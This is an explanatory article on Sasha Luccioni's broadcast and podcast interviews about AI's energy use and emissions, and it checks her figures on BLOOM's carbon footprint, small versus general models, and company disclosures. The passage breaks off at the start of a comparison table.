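# Sasha Luccioni's podcast and broadcast interviews on AI's environmental footprint

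## Who Luccioni is, the interviews, and her message in 2022

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist in Montreal who measures the energy use and carbon dioxide emissions of AI systems. In 2021 she joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, where she co-wrote one of the first studies to estimate the emissions of a large language model, the text-generating AI behind chatbots. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, radio programmes and podcasts began interviewing her regularly. In those interviews she made four arguments: researchers should measure AI's emissions, people should use small models where they are good enough, companies should publish their energy figures, and AI's present harms deserve attention ahead of the risk of human extinction. Measurement came first, and the other arguments depend on it to varying degrees.

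### Career

Luccioni's parents are both mathematicians, and she chose linguistics partly to get away from mathematics. According to her *CV*, she earned a degree in language science in Paris, a master's in cognitive science at the École Normale Supérieure and, in 2018, a doctorate in cognitive computing at the Université du Québec à Montréal. She worked on dialogue systems at the speech-technology company Nuance and then on applied AI at the bank Morgan Stanley. In 2019 she moved to Mila, Montreal's AI research institute, as a postdoctoral researcher with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Their project used AI to create images of what climate change might do to particular places. She was also a founding member of Climate Change AI, a volunteer organisation that applies machine learning to climate problems.

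There are two accounts of why she left the bank. According to Trellis' 2026 profile, *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*, she was worried about how to justify AI's emissions and water use. In 2022 she said, more broadly, that the problems were interesting and the salary was excellent, but she wanted to do work the world needed. The 2022 account fits the dates better. Her CV lists a press report of her departure from February 2019, four months before the publication of the paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues that she credits with drawing her into AI's emissions.

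In May 2026, Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, a former head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group, which advises large companies on the environmental impact of the AI they use (Hemmadi, 2026). She had recently left Hugging Face. She gave all the interviews below while working there, so she was speaking as an employee of an AI company whose business depends on people sharing models openly.

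### The interviews

Muller conducted the first interview in 2022 for *Machine Learning Experts*, an in-house Hugging Face series, with an audience of engineers. Luccioni then appeared on public radio in Marketplace's *AI's carbon footprint is growing. Is it worth it?* (2023), and her own list of media appearances includes a Bloomberg broadcast from the next month. That autumn she recorded BetaKit's *Hugging Face's Sasha Luccioni on tracking the ethical and environmental impacts* at a conference in Montreal, and joined Strubell as a guest of Bender and Hanna (2023) in *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*.

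Her busiest year for interviews was 2024. She spoke to Azhar (2024) in *Managing AI's Carbon Footprint*, and at greater length and in more technical detail to Bashir in *Connecting the Dots Between AI's Environmental and Social Impacts*. TED Radio Hour's *ChatGPT vs. the climate* (2024) was for a general audience on NPR, the US public radio network, and TWIML AI Podcast's *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni* (2024) was for practitioners. Marx (2024) interviewed her in *Generative AI Is a Climate Disaster* for a podcast critical of the technology industry. In 2025 she appeared on television in France 24's *Paris AI Summit* (2025) and spoke in Pioneers of AI's *The hidden environmental costs of a single AI prompt* (2025).

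| Date | Programme | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | *Machine Learning Experts*, with Muller | Company series, transcript | Her career; measuring and cutting emissions |
| 20 April 2023 | Marketplace Tech, from Marketplace | Radio and podcast, edited transcript | Emissions from training and hardware |
| May 2023 | *Going Viral*, Bloomberg | Broadcast | Potential risks of AI |
| Autumn 2023 | BetaKit Podcast | Podcast, live at the ALL IN conference | Ethics, climate and open data |
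| 6 November 2023 (recording) | *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, with Bender and Hanna | Podcast, with Emma Strubell | Disputed estimates of AI's footprint |
| 10 January 2024 | *Exponential View*, with Azhar | Podcast, 34 minutes | AI's footprint and ways to manage it |
| April 2024 | *The Gradient*, with Bashir | Podcast, 63 minutes | Emissions, model size, bias in image models |
| 10 May 2024 | TED Radio Hour, NPR | Radio and podcast | Hidden environmental costs |
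| 3 June 2024 | TWIML AI Podcast | Podcast | Energy ratings for models |
| 18 July 2024 | *Tech Won't Save Us*, with Marx | Podcast, transcript | Climate costs of generative AI |
| 8 February 2025 | France 24 English | Television, transcript | Transparency; data centres in France |
| 4 June 2025 | Pioneers of AI | Podcast | The footprint of one prompt |

Neither her CV nor her list of appearances includes a CBC radio or television interview; the one CBC entry, from 2021, is a news article.

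### How to count the carbon

An AI model uses electricity in two phases. Training is the one-time computation that produces the model from data. Inference is the computation the finished model runs each time somebody sends it a request. She told Marx that training a large language model takes about a thousand GPUs (specialised chips) one to three months. In the transcript, she then equates this with a year on a single GPU, which must be a slip, because one chip would need more than 80 years to do what a thousand chips do in a month.

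Electricity turns into emissions at a rate that depends on where it comes from. Carbon intensity is the name for that rate: the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent that a grid emits for each kilowatt-hour it supplies. ("Equivalent" means that other greenhouse gases are converted by their warming effect, so that a tonne of methane counts as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) A coal-heavy grid has a high carbon intensity, a nuclear or hydroelectric one a low one. The whole calculation is then a single multiplication:

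emissions = energy used × carbon intensity

The worked case behind much of what Luccioni later said in public is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. More than a thousand researchers produced it in a year-long collaboration called BigScience, and trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. She co-chaired the project's working group on carbon. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, could not meter the chips throughout the 118-day run, so they multiplied 1,082,990 GPU-hours by each chip's rated maximum of 0.4 kilowatts. That gives 433,196 kilowatt-hours. The French grid emitted about 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, so:

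433,196 kWh × 0.057 kg per kWh ≈ 24,700 kg, or 24.7 tonnes

For GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, they took figures from an earlier paper by David Patterson and colleagues:

1,287,000 kWh × 0.429 kg per kWh ≈ 552,000 kg, or 552 tonnes

The two figures differ 22-fold, but GPT-3's 552 tonnes include the data centre's overhead, such as cooling, and BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes do not. A fair comparison would either remove the overhead from GPT-3's figure or add it to BLOOM's.

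| | BLOOM | GPT-3 | GPT-3 relative to BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 57 g/kWh | 429 g/kWh | 7.5 times |
| Energy, without overhead | 433 MWh | about 1,170 MWh | 2.7 times |
| Emissions, without overhead | 25 tonnes | 502 tonnes | 20 times |
| Energy, with overhead | about 520 MWh | 1,287 MWh | 2.5 times |
| Emissions, with overhead | 30 tonnes | 552 tonnes | about 19 times |

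GPT-3 therefore emitted about 20 times as much carbon as BLOOM, 502 tonnes against 25. Most of the difference came from the grid, which was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive as BLOOM's, while GPT-3 used 2.7 times as much energy. GPT-3 would have emitted about 67 tonnes on French electricity, and BLOOM about 186 on GPT-3's grid. These figures don't show that BLOOM's design was especially efficient. Meta's OPT, which is almost the same size, used less energy than BLOOM (324 megawatt-hours) but emitted 70 tonnes because its grid was four times as carbon-intensive.

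Other estimates of BLOOM's emissions also depend on the location assumed. To compare models as if they had all been trained in one place, *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's next family of language models, applied the US average of 385 grams to all of them. At that rate, and with the paper's slightly higher energy estimate, BLOOM's 27 tonnes become roughly 180. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) put BLOOM at 220 tonnes because its model for filling in missing data assumed a different location and electricity mix. Even with a good energy estimate, researchers who don't know where a model was trained can get its emissions wrong by several times.

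### Why BLOOM's total doubles

The 24.7 tonnes cover only the electricity the chips used while working. Luccioni and her colleagues wanted something closer to a life cycle assessment, which follows a product from raw materials to disposal, and they had enough data to add two more items.

One was the power that the rest of the system draws. On the part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM, they measured 27 kilowatts with the servers off, for networking, cooling and maintenance. Servers that were on but idle added 64 kilowatts, and the training itself added another 109. Nearly half the power therefore went to keeping the machine available. Over the whole run, that share came to 256,646 kilowatt-hours, which produced 14.6 tonnes of emissions.

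Manufacturing was the other. Making a comparable server emits about 2,500 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Nvidia published no figure for its GPUs, so the team used an outside lower-bound estimate of 150 kilograms each. They spread these emissions over six years of use at 85 per cent occupancy and assigned BLOOM a share based on the hours it used. That share was 7.6 tonnes for the servers and 3.6 tonnes for the GPUs.

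24.7 (computing) + 14.6 (idle power and infrastructure) + 11.2 (manufacturing) = 50.5 tonnes

The first two items in the 50.5-tonne estimate probably overlap. The computing figure assumes that every chip ran at its rated maximum, which already includes the power it draws when idle, and the team then added idle power on top. Using the measured total of 200 kilowatts over 118 days gives about 32 tonnes for electricity instead of 39. The manufacturing figure, however, is low because it uses a minimum for the GPUs and leaves out network switches and cooling equipment. The team wrote that they wanted to find the relative size of each part and did not claim an exact number. The estimate serves that purpose well, since it shows that counting only working chips misses a large share of the footprint.

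The 50.5-tonne figure also excludes emissions after training, although TIME described it in a 2024 profile as the model's emissions over its life cycle. It also leaves out the smaller models and trial runs that led to the final one. Computing electricity alone accounted for 66.3 tonnes across the whole BigScience project, and the final training run was only 37 per cent of that.

The team also made an early attempt at measuring inference, tracking a copy of BLOOM on Google's cloud for about 18 days while it answered 230,768 requests. The copy used 914 kilowatt-hours, or about 4 watt-hours per request, and roughly three quarters of that energy went to keeping the model in memory. At this pace, it would have taken some 23 years to use as much energy as training had. Its emissions would have matched the training run's 24.7 tonnes in under four years, because it ran in a region of the United States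 where electricity had a carbon intensity of 394 grams per kilowatt-hour. Traffic averaged only 558 requests an hour, which is very low for a chatbot, so the test doesn't show how training and use compare for a popular product.

BLOOM is also small by later standards. The 2025 study's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, is about 15,000 tonnes.

### May 2022: measure, move, change the default

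When Muller interviewed Luccioni, the BLOOM study was months from publication, and she was in the middle of the work and enjoying it. Her group had come across a physics project that accounted for its video calls, commutes and emails in a pie chart with 37 categories, and had wondered about doing the same.

She traced her interest to the paper by Strubell and colleagues, which had found that developing one language model, including all the trial configurations, could emit as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. The figure was widely repeated, but Luccioni doubted it: "that doesn't sound right, it can't be all models, right?" So she and her colleagues built an online calculator that estimates emissions from the hardware, hours and location a researcher enters. She then helped create CodeCarbon, a software package that runs alongside a program and reports its estimated emissions at the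 end. Her team later used it to measure BLOOM's inference.

Her first piece of advice was to measure, and she asked people to do little more than start. The BLOOM paper acknowledges that different measurement tools give markedly different estimates, and that few machine-learning authors used any of them.

Her second piece of advice was to choose where and when to compute. She said Australia runs on coal and Quebec on hydroelectricity, so picking Quebec cuts emissions "by around a hundredfold". A study she had just co-written supports the direction of her claim. According to a summary in AI in Business' *Getting a read on the carbon footprint*, the researchers logged the energy of training runs that ranged from an hour on one GPU to eight days on 256, then calculated what each would have emitted in 16 regions during 2020. Region made the biggest difference. The study also supports her doubt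 about the five cars, since the smallest models emitted about as much as charging a phone, while the largest, only 13 per cent of the way through its training, emitted nearly as much as powering an American home for a year.

A hundredfold saving, though, is about the maximum. Coal power emits very roughly 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the clean grid would have to emit 10 grams or less. France, at 57 grams, is already far cleaner than most places, and its grid was 7.5 times cleaner than GPT-3's. The saving also applies only to electricity. BLOOM's 11.2 tonnes of manufacturing emissions would have been the same in Montreal, Paris or Sydney.

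The third suggestion, making the low-carbon region the default, was the most interesting because it didn't depend on anyone caring about emissions. Engineers who rent cloud computers mostly accept whatever region the provider offers first. Luccioni, who trained in cognitive science, compared this to the effect of a shop putting apples or chocolate bars beside the till. If the default were Montreal, a low-carbon region, people would train their models there without a thought, provided the hardware was available. She noted that Google and Amazon had begun to tag their low-carbon regions. Engineers still have to choose a tagged region themselves, and only the cloud companies could make it the default.

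She didn't press them to in this interview. Her listeners were engineers, and she spoke as one of them about colleagues who cycle to work and eat less meat but had never connected those habits with their jobs. For companies just starting to think about the climate, she suggested "low-hanging fruits", such as changing a setting at no cost. She spent at least as long on what machine learning could do for the climate, from forecasting electricity demand to spotting wildfires in satellite images. When Muller asked whether people should fear AI taking over the world, she answered that this was really far off and turned to how people use AI now. She was helping to build a large model herself, and she never suggested that anyone should build fewer of them.

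## Small task-specific models instead of general ones

By April 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, Luccioni had begun to question the size of models too. She told Marketplace that many jobs didn't need a large model. Search engines, for example, already ran on small, efficient AI models, she said, and companies now wanted to replace these with language models 1,000 times bigger. She couldn't imagine the results getting 1,000 times better. The figure was rhetorical, since nobody had yet systematically compared how much energy small specialised models and large general ones use per query. She and two colleagues published such a comparison in November 2023, and her later interviews drew on it.

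Luccioni's argument hardly changed over three years. It was a main subject of her TWIML AI Podcast episode in June 2024, and she gave a fuller version on Tech Won't Save Us a month later. She said there that she had worked on AI for banks and cars and had never heard a client ask for a model that does everything. Clients want one job done, often in one field. A bank, for example, needs a model that interprets "bull" and "bear" as traders do. She accepted that a general model makes sense for a company selling a tool like ChatGPT. In NPR's *How tech companies could shrink AI's climate footprint* (2025), her example was a firm that wants to summarise PDFs. A month later, on Pioneers of AI, she compared choosing a model to choosing transport. People can walk or cycle to the local pharmacy and take the car when they go further. She made the case again in Fortune's *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal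 comes as AI data center backlash grows* (2026), which adds that small systems can sometimes run on a company's own machines, with less risk to its data.

### Matching and generating

Luccioni's explanation for the difference in energy starts with how a system finds an answer. Take her usual question, the capital of Canada. An extractive search system has already turned every document it holds into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. When the question arrives, the system turns that into a vector as well and looks for the document whose vector points in the most similar direction. The measure she mentioned is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

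similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Computers can calculate this score very quickly. Luccioni built such systems in her first job, and she said they could run on a laptop.

A generative system writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs again and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might answer "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" where the extractive system would return "Ottawa", and every extra word uses more energy. Luccioni said a full sentence isn't worth the extra energy when looking up facts, particularly as the system may make the answer up.

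### What the study measured

In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) tested 88 models on 10 tasks. Eighty were specialised models, eight of the most downloaded on Hugging Face for each task. The other eight were general-purpose: four from Google's Flan-T5 family and four BLOOMz models, which are versions of BLOOM with extra training on instructions. The team tested each specialised model on 1,000 queries from each of three datasets for its task, with ten runs of every set, and measured the energy used with CodeCarbon. They tested the general-purpose models on three of the tasks: text classification, question answering and summarisation.

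These are the averages for the specialised models. (A kilowatt-hour per 1,000 queries is the same as a watt-hour per query.)

| Task | Watt-hours per query |
|---|---|
| Classifying a text | 0.002 |
| Extracting an answer from a text | 0.003 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.003 |
| Labelling the words in a text | 0.004 |
| Classifying an image | 0.007 |
| Detecting objects in an image | 0.038 |
| Generating text (ten tokens) | 0.047 |
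| Summarising | 0.049 |
| Captioning an image | 0.063 |
| Generating an image | 2.9 |

On average, generating an image took about 1,450 times as much energy as classifying a text. The image models varied widely, though. Half used less than 1.35 watt-hours per image, and the most energy-intensive used 11.5.

The study's design limits how well these numbers apply to a commercial chatbot. The largest general model had 11 billion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3, and the team couldn't test any of the companies' own models. In the question-answering tests, the general models' answers averaged between one and about five tokens, whereas a chatbot may write several paragraphs. The smaller models and shorter answers would both make the measured gap smaller than the real one. On the other hand, the team sent queries one at a time, while a busy service processes many together and so uses less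 energy on each. They also ran each model on one chip of an eight-chip machine and counted the idle power of the other seven.

### When use overtakes training

The study also gave Luccioni her claim about when a model's use overtakes its training. She told Tech Won't Save Us that this takes 200 to 500 million queries, and that ChatGPT, with tens of millions a day, would get there in a couple of weeks. The calculation divides the energy of training by the energy of one query. For the largest BLOOMz model, including its extra training:

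(51,686 kWh + 7,571 kWh) / 0.0001 kWh per query ≈ 593 million queries

The smallest model breaks even at 205 million queries. A service that answers 20 million queries a day reaches 200 million in 10 days and 500 million in 25, so Luccioni's arithmetic is right, although the top of the measured range is closer to 600 million, which would take 30 days.

But she was combining ChatGPT's traffic with four models that ChatGPT doesn't use. The team had training figures only for BLOOMz, whose tested versions ran from 560 million to 7 billion parameters. A larger model takes more energy to train and to run, so its break-even point could be higher or lower than theirs. The full-size BLOOM would break even after only about 108 million requests, but that figure comes from the test on a little-used server. The paper's "weeks or months" is a reasonable guess for a very popular service, but most models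 never get that much traffic.

Companies' own estimates from the period also suggest that using models, known as inference, accounts for a large part of the total, though they measure different things. Luccioni and colleagues cite Amazon's cloud division, which estimated that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of its customers' demand for machine-learning computing, and Google, which estimated that it made up 60 per cent of the company's machine-learning energy use. Meta attributed about a third of its machine-learning carbon footprint to inference.

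### Where "30 times" comes from

Luccioni's most repeated claim is that a generative model uses 30 times as much energy as an extractive one to answer a question. The closest support for this in the paper is a result on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, where the most efficient specialised models emitted 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 queries and general models emitted 10 grams, 33 times as much. Other comparisons in the paper give much smaller ratios.

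| Comparison | Specialised (g per 1,000 queries) | General (g per 1,000 queries) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, most efficient specialised models | 0.3 | 10 | 33 |
| Answering questions, one BERT model against the smallest general ones | 0.70 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Classifying text, one BERT model against Flan-T5-XL | 0.32 | 2.66 | 8 |
| Classifying text, the same BERT model against BLOOMz-7B | 0.32 | 4.67 | 15 |
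| Summarising | 4 to 10 | 20 to 30 | 2 to 7.5 |

(BERT is a family of language models that Google introduced in 2018 and later used in its search engine. The paper's grams correspond to a grid of about 140 grams per kilowatt-hour, although it reports 298 for Oregon, where the tests ran. This doesn't affect the ratios.)

The "30 times" figure is fair only with "up to" in front of it. Luccioni has said it both ways. She told Tech Won't Save Us "like 30 times more energy" and Pioneers of AI that it "can use like 20 to 30 times more". In a TED talk transcribed in Metacast's *We're doing AI all wrong. Here's how to get it right* (2025), she said "up to 30".

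Her explanation, that generating every word uses so much energy, also seems to account for only part of the gap in these figures. On the science questions the BLOOMz models' answers averaged little more than one token, so they had very little text to generate. Size seems to matter a great deal. The smallest Flan-T5 has fewer parameters than the BERT model in the second row and still emitted 3.4 times as much, which is roughly the effect of the difference in design. Larger ratios appear when the general model is also much bigger. In the TED talk she said that SmolLM, a family of small language models from Hugging Face, used 0.007 watt-hours to name the capital of Canada, and that DeepSeek, a very large Chinese model, used 150 times as much. SmolLM is generative too, yet its figure is only about twice the study's average for extracting an answer. The two figures come from different tests, so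 the comparison is rough, but it supports her advice to choose a small model more strongly than her advice to avoid a generative one.

Other people repeated the number as a comparison with search engines, which the study did not measure. An AFP report published in September 2024 by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, opens with a warning that generative AI uses 30 times more energy than "a traditional search engine", and attributes it to Luccioni. The host of *Pioneers of AI* told listeners that a prompt for a thank-you note takes 20 to 30 times more energy than an internet search. The extractive models in the study marked the answer in a short passage the researchers had supplied, which is one step of what a search engine might do. Luccioni's own talk of searching the web made the confusion easy. Yet in the same *Pioneers* episode she dismissed a similar claim, that ChatGPT uses ten times as much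 energy as Google, because "both of those numbers, people just invented them". Her objection also applies to the host's comparison, since OpenAI had given her no figure for a ChatGPT query.

### Objections to using small models

One general model can replace dozens of specialised ones, each of which somebody has to choose, install and maintain. Luccioni and colleagues accept that training one model for many tasks can save training energy, but they argue that heavy use can cancel the saving. Their argument holds for a company with a constant stream of similar queries, but it's less clear for occasional jobs. A specialised model that sits idle on its own server all day wastes power, as BLOOM did, while other people's requests keep a shared general model in use. Small models partly avoid this problem because they can run on a laptop that is already on.

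A harder objection is that small models may perform worse, and the study partly supports it. In the text-classification tests, the specialised models varied widely in accuracy and the general ones were more accurate on average, so users who download a small model can end up with a poor one. Luccioni replies in *Pioneers of AI* that 99 per cent accuracy may not be worth ten times the energy needed for 97 or 98. Her example was hypothetical, but UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, reports a similar result from its own experiments. Replacing a large general model with small specialised ones for repetitive tasks such as translation and summarising cut energy use by up to 90 per cent with "strong performance". Techniques that keep the large model, such as shortening prompts and storing the model's numbers less precisely, cut its energy use by up to 75 per cent without a loss of accuracy.

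In the TED talk, Luccioni went further and said that small language models keep "the same level of performance", but a model with 135 million parameters can't do everything that one 5,000 times bigger can. The claim on *Pioneers of AI* is the more modest one that SmolLM models, made by her employer at the time, beat others of their size. The paper's conclusion is easier to defend because it covers only well-defined tasks, such as web search and navigation.

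It is also unclear whether the amounts matter. At the study's average, generating 1,000 short pieces of text takes about as much electricity as charging a phone twice. Images take more. The best-known comparison, reported in *Dawn*, is that one high-definition image uses as much energy as a full phone charge. The current version of the paper gives half a charge, and only for the least efficient model. The comparison changed because the US Environmental Protection Agency raised its estimate of the energy a phone charge takes from 12 watt-hours to 22, not because the energy per image fell.

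Luccioni started with the example of web search in 2023. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of the 485 that the world's data centres used in 2025. This makes search a weak example of a climate problem, though it doesn't make the replacement worthwhile. Video generation and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) are better examples, because the IEA finds that they can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

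The price of using AI is also falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) drops 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents, 725 times less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they don't measure energy use, but the IEA reports that energy per AI task has also fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, general models would close a 30-fold gap with today's specialised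 models in about 18 months. Specialised models benefit from better chips too, so the ratio between the two kinds' energy use may last even as the amounts become tiny.

### The rebound effect

Luccioni argues that people respond to falling costs by using more. The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency gain that extra use cancels out. When extra use exceeds the gain and total consumption rises, economists call it Jevons' paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as engines needed less of it. Luccioni raised the paradox with Bashir on The Gradient in 2024 and later told Pioneers of AI that something similar was happening with AI, where the chips keep improving, "yet we're still using more".

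The IEA's figures for 2025 fit this well. While energy per task fell at least tenfold, electricity use rose 17 per cent in data centres as a whole and 50 per cent in those focused on AI. The relation is simple:

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

If energy per task falls to a tenth and total energy use still rises by half, the number of tasks must have grown 15-fold. The major providers reported about three times as many active users, so the other factor of five would have to come from more queries per person or more demanding ones. This estimate is rough, because AI data centres also train models and the tenfold fall applies to a task of constant difficulty. But it does show that efficiency alone didn't reduce the total. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030 to 950 terawatt-hours, about 3 per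 cent of the world's electricity, and that use by AI-focused ones will triple.

Whether this is Jevons' paradox depends on what caused the growth. Lower costs surely encouraged use, but the models also became far more capable, and five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Demand might have soared even if efficiency hadn't improved. Luccioni's claim that efficiency hasn't solved the problem is well supported, but the case is weaker if she means that efficiency made it worse. The rebound effect also applies to her own remedy. A firm that uses a small model to cut its energy per query by 90 per cent will save no energy if it then runs ten times as many queries.

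### How useful chatbots turned out to be

The whole argument depends on a judgement about benefits, since a useful enough system can justify high energy use. In 2023 Luccioni told Marketplace that chatbots were cool but that she didn't see them as "groundbreakingly useful in society". In 2024 she told Tech Won't Save Us that generative AI was irreplaceable for very few uses, and suggested that it might become too expensive to maintain once people noticed.

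By 2026, events had weakened Luccioni's 2024 claim. The IEA says AI providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled and that AI had a growing role in mathematics papers. Popularity alone wouldn't refute her, because people also use things that do them little good. The mathematics is stronger evidence, because general-purpose models have now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which is groundbreaking by any ordinary meaning of the word. Her point that many everyday queries have a good substitute still holds. She had softened the claim herself by 2025, when she told *Pioneers of AI* that using AI for in-depth research "really makes sense", though she looked up simple facts with an ordinary search engine and used ChatGPT mainly to think of titles for her papers.

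In that interview she also made the narrower claim that large language models had done little so far to fight climate change and had "yet to prove their worth" there. The advances in mathematics don't contradict this. The AI that does help, by detecting methane leaks or monitoring wildlife, is often small enough to run on a phone. In her TED talk she gives the example of Rainforest Connection, which listens for illegal logging with models that run on old mobile phones and solar panels. The IEA estimates that established uses of AI, such as monitoring grids and optimising industrial processes, could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final consumption, if companies adopt them widely. It doesn't say how much of the saving would need a large language model.

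## Company disclosure and energy ratings

People can only choose an efficient model if they know how much energy each one uses. The engineers Luccioni advised in 2022 could measure this by running CodeCarbon on their own programs, but nobody outside OpenAI could do that with ChatGPT. In March 2023 she tried to estimate its emissions from the few facts OpenAI had made public. "It could be three raccoons in a trench coat," she said in a print interview for Bloomberg's *Artificial Intelligence Is Booming*. Bloomberg explained that with real figures, governments and companies might decide that a large model was worth its electricity for cancer research but not for writing rejected Seinfeld scripts.

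In July 2024, Luccioni made a broader complaint on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. She said that before ChatGPT, papers on new models usually gave at least a rough number of hours on a particular kind of chip, but that papers from company labs no longer did. She added that some researchers now told her the environmental impact didn't matter because they were working on artificial general intelligence.

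Luccioni thought the secrecy was pointless, since nobody could copy a model from a rough figure for its computing time. That is true, because copying it would take the code and the data. But a company may still have a commercial reason to hide its energy use per query, since competitors could use the figure to estimate roughly what each answer costs to produce and how large the model is. EcoLogits, a tool described by the AI Energy Score project, estimates the energy use of closed models from their rumoured sizes, and a competitor could reverse the calculation to estimate a model's size from its energy use.

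Some companies couldn't publish their energy use because they hadn't measured it. Staff at cloud providers told Luccioni that they didn't track how much energy each job took, and customers who had switched to generative AI knew only what they paid Amazon or Microsoft.

### Nvidia's chips

Luccioni had been asking Nvidia for the carbon footprint of its GPUs since her work on BLOOM. Apple and Intel publish such figures for individual products. Nvidia told her that its supply chain was complex. She replied on Tech Won't Save Us that a single supplier in Taiwan made all of its GPUs, and that a company with Nvidia's market power could demand the numbers.

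In the same answer she wrongly said that Taiwan's electricity is "a hundred percent coal based". Coal generates roughly 40 per cent of it and natural gas about as much, so the grid emits around half as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as coal alone would. A year later, on Pioneers of AI, she said only that the energy was "pretty carbon intensive", and the host added, correctly, that most of it comes from fossil fuels.

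Nvidia has since published some of what she asked for. Nvidia (2025) released carbon footprints for two of its eight-GPU baseboards, the HGX H100 and the newer HGX B200. The consultancy WSP carried out the H100 study, according to Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, and an outside party reviewed it. Introl's *Carbon Accounting for AI Workloads* gives the H100 board's total as 1,312 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 164 per GPU. That is close to the 150 kilograms Luccioni's team assumed for BLOOM's older chips. Using 164 would raise the GPUs' contribution to BLOOM's footprint from 3.6 tonnes to 3.9.

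The components listed in Nvidia's summary for the B200 board add up to about 2,140 kilograms, or 94 per cent of its carbon footprint, so the total is about 2,280 kilograms. Making each board emits about 74 per cent more carbon than making its predecessor, although Nvidia emphasises that it cut manufacturing emissions by 24 per cent relative to the computing a board can do. Memory seems to account for about half of the B200's footprint, and Nvidia buys it from other companies, so Luccioni's picture of a single supplier was too simple.

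In 2023 Luccioni predicted to Bloomberg that GPUs would turn out to emit as much as a small country: "It's going to be bananas." Manufacturing a million H100s would emit 164,000 tonnes, far less than that. But running them at their full 700 watts for a year on the average American grid would emit about 2.4 million tonnes, roughly as much as Malta. At that rate, the emissions from powering a chip match those from making it in about 25 days, or in nearly six months on French electricity. Nvidia reports emissions from its supply chain but not from the electricity its customers' chips use, so its accounts omit the emissions that might confirm her prediction.

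The new footprints also count only carbon emitted before the product leaves the factory. Nvidia's summaries don't cover water or rare metals, which Luccioni had also asked about. In August 2026, Climatiq's *NVIDIA Corporation*, an entry in a database of product footprints, still listed only two products.

### What one query uses

In an episode of Pioneers of AI dated 4 June 2025, Luccioni said of OpenAI, "They've never given us a number and I don't think they will." Six days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water (quoted in Willison, 2025).

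Luccioni dismissed Altman's figure for an average query, telling WIRED that "he could have pulled that out of his ass," as quoted in a summary of Taft (2025) in *How Much Energy Does AI Use?*. Altman hadn't explained what an average query was or whether the figure included images, training or cooling, and OpenAI didn't answer WIRED's request for details. Her prediction had proved wrong within a week, but her complaint still held because nobody could check the figure or compare it with another.

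Google published a figure with a method in August. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used the company's own power readings to work out the energy for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant:

0.14 (AI chips) + 0.06 (other processors and memory) + 0.02 (idle machines) + 0.02 (cooling and power supply) = 0.24 Wh

When the team counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, the result fell to 0.10 watt-hours. Many outside tests measure something like this smaller amount. The team left out training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

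Google also reported a median rather than a mean. It ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the one that served the middle prompt, and used that model's average. This describes a typical user's experience well, but the most demanding prompts could use 100 times as much energy without changing the result. An outsider would need the mean and the number of prompts to calculate Google's total, and the paper gives neither.

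The paper's carbon figure, 0.03 grams per prompt, depends on how Google accounts for its electricity. It subtracts the clean energy it buys, which lowers the rate from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. With the actual grids' rate, and the paper's 0.01 grams for hardware, the total would be three times as high:

0.24 Wh × 0.345 g per Wh + 0.01 g ≈ 0.09 g

Vahdat and Dean (2025) acknowledge in *How much energy does Google's AI use?* that no independent party verified the data. Luccioni still welcomed the release, telling MIT Technology Review for *In a first, Google has released data*, "I'm really happy that they put this out." She approved of Google's number but had dismissed Altman's, which was similar in size, so her objection was to the missing method rather than the low result.

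The French company Mistral had published the broadest disclosure a month earlier. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life cycle assessment of the company's model Mistral Large 2, done with a consultancy and the French environment agency and reviewed by two other firms. Training the model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but the company didn't give separate figures for each. A 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, emitted 1.14 grams.

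| | OpenAI | Mistral | Google |
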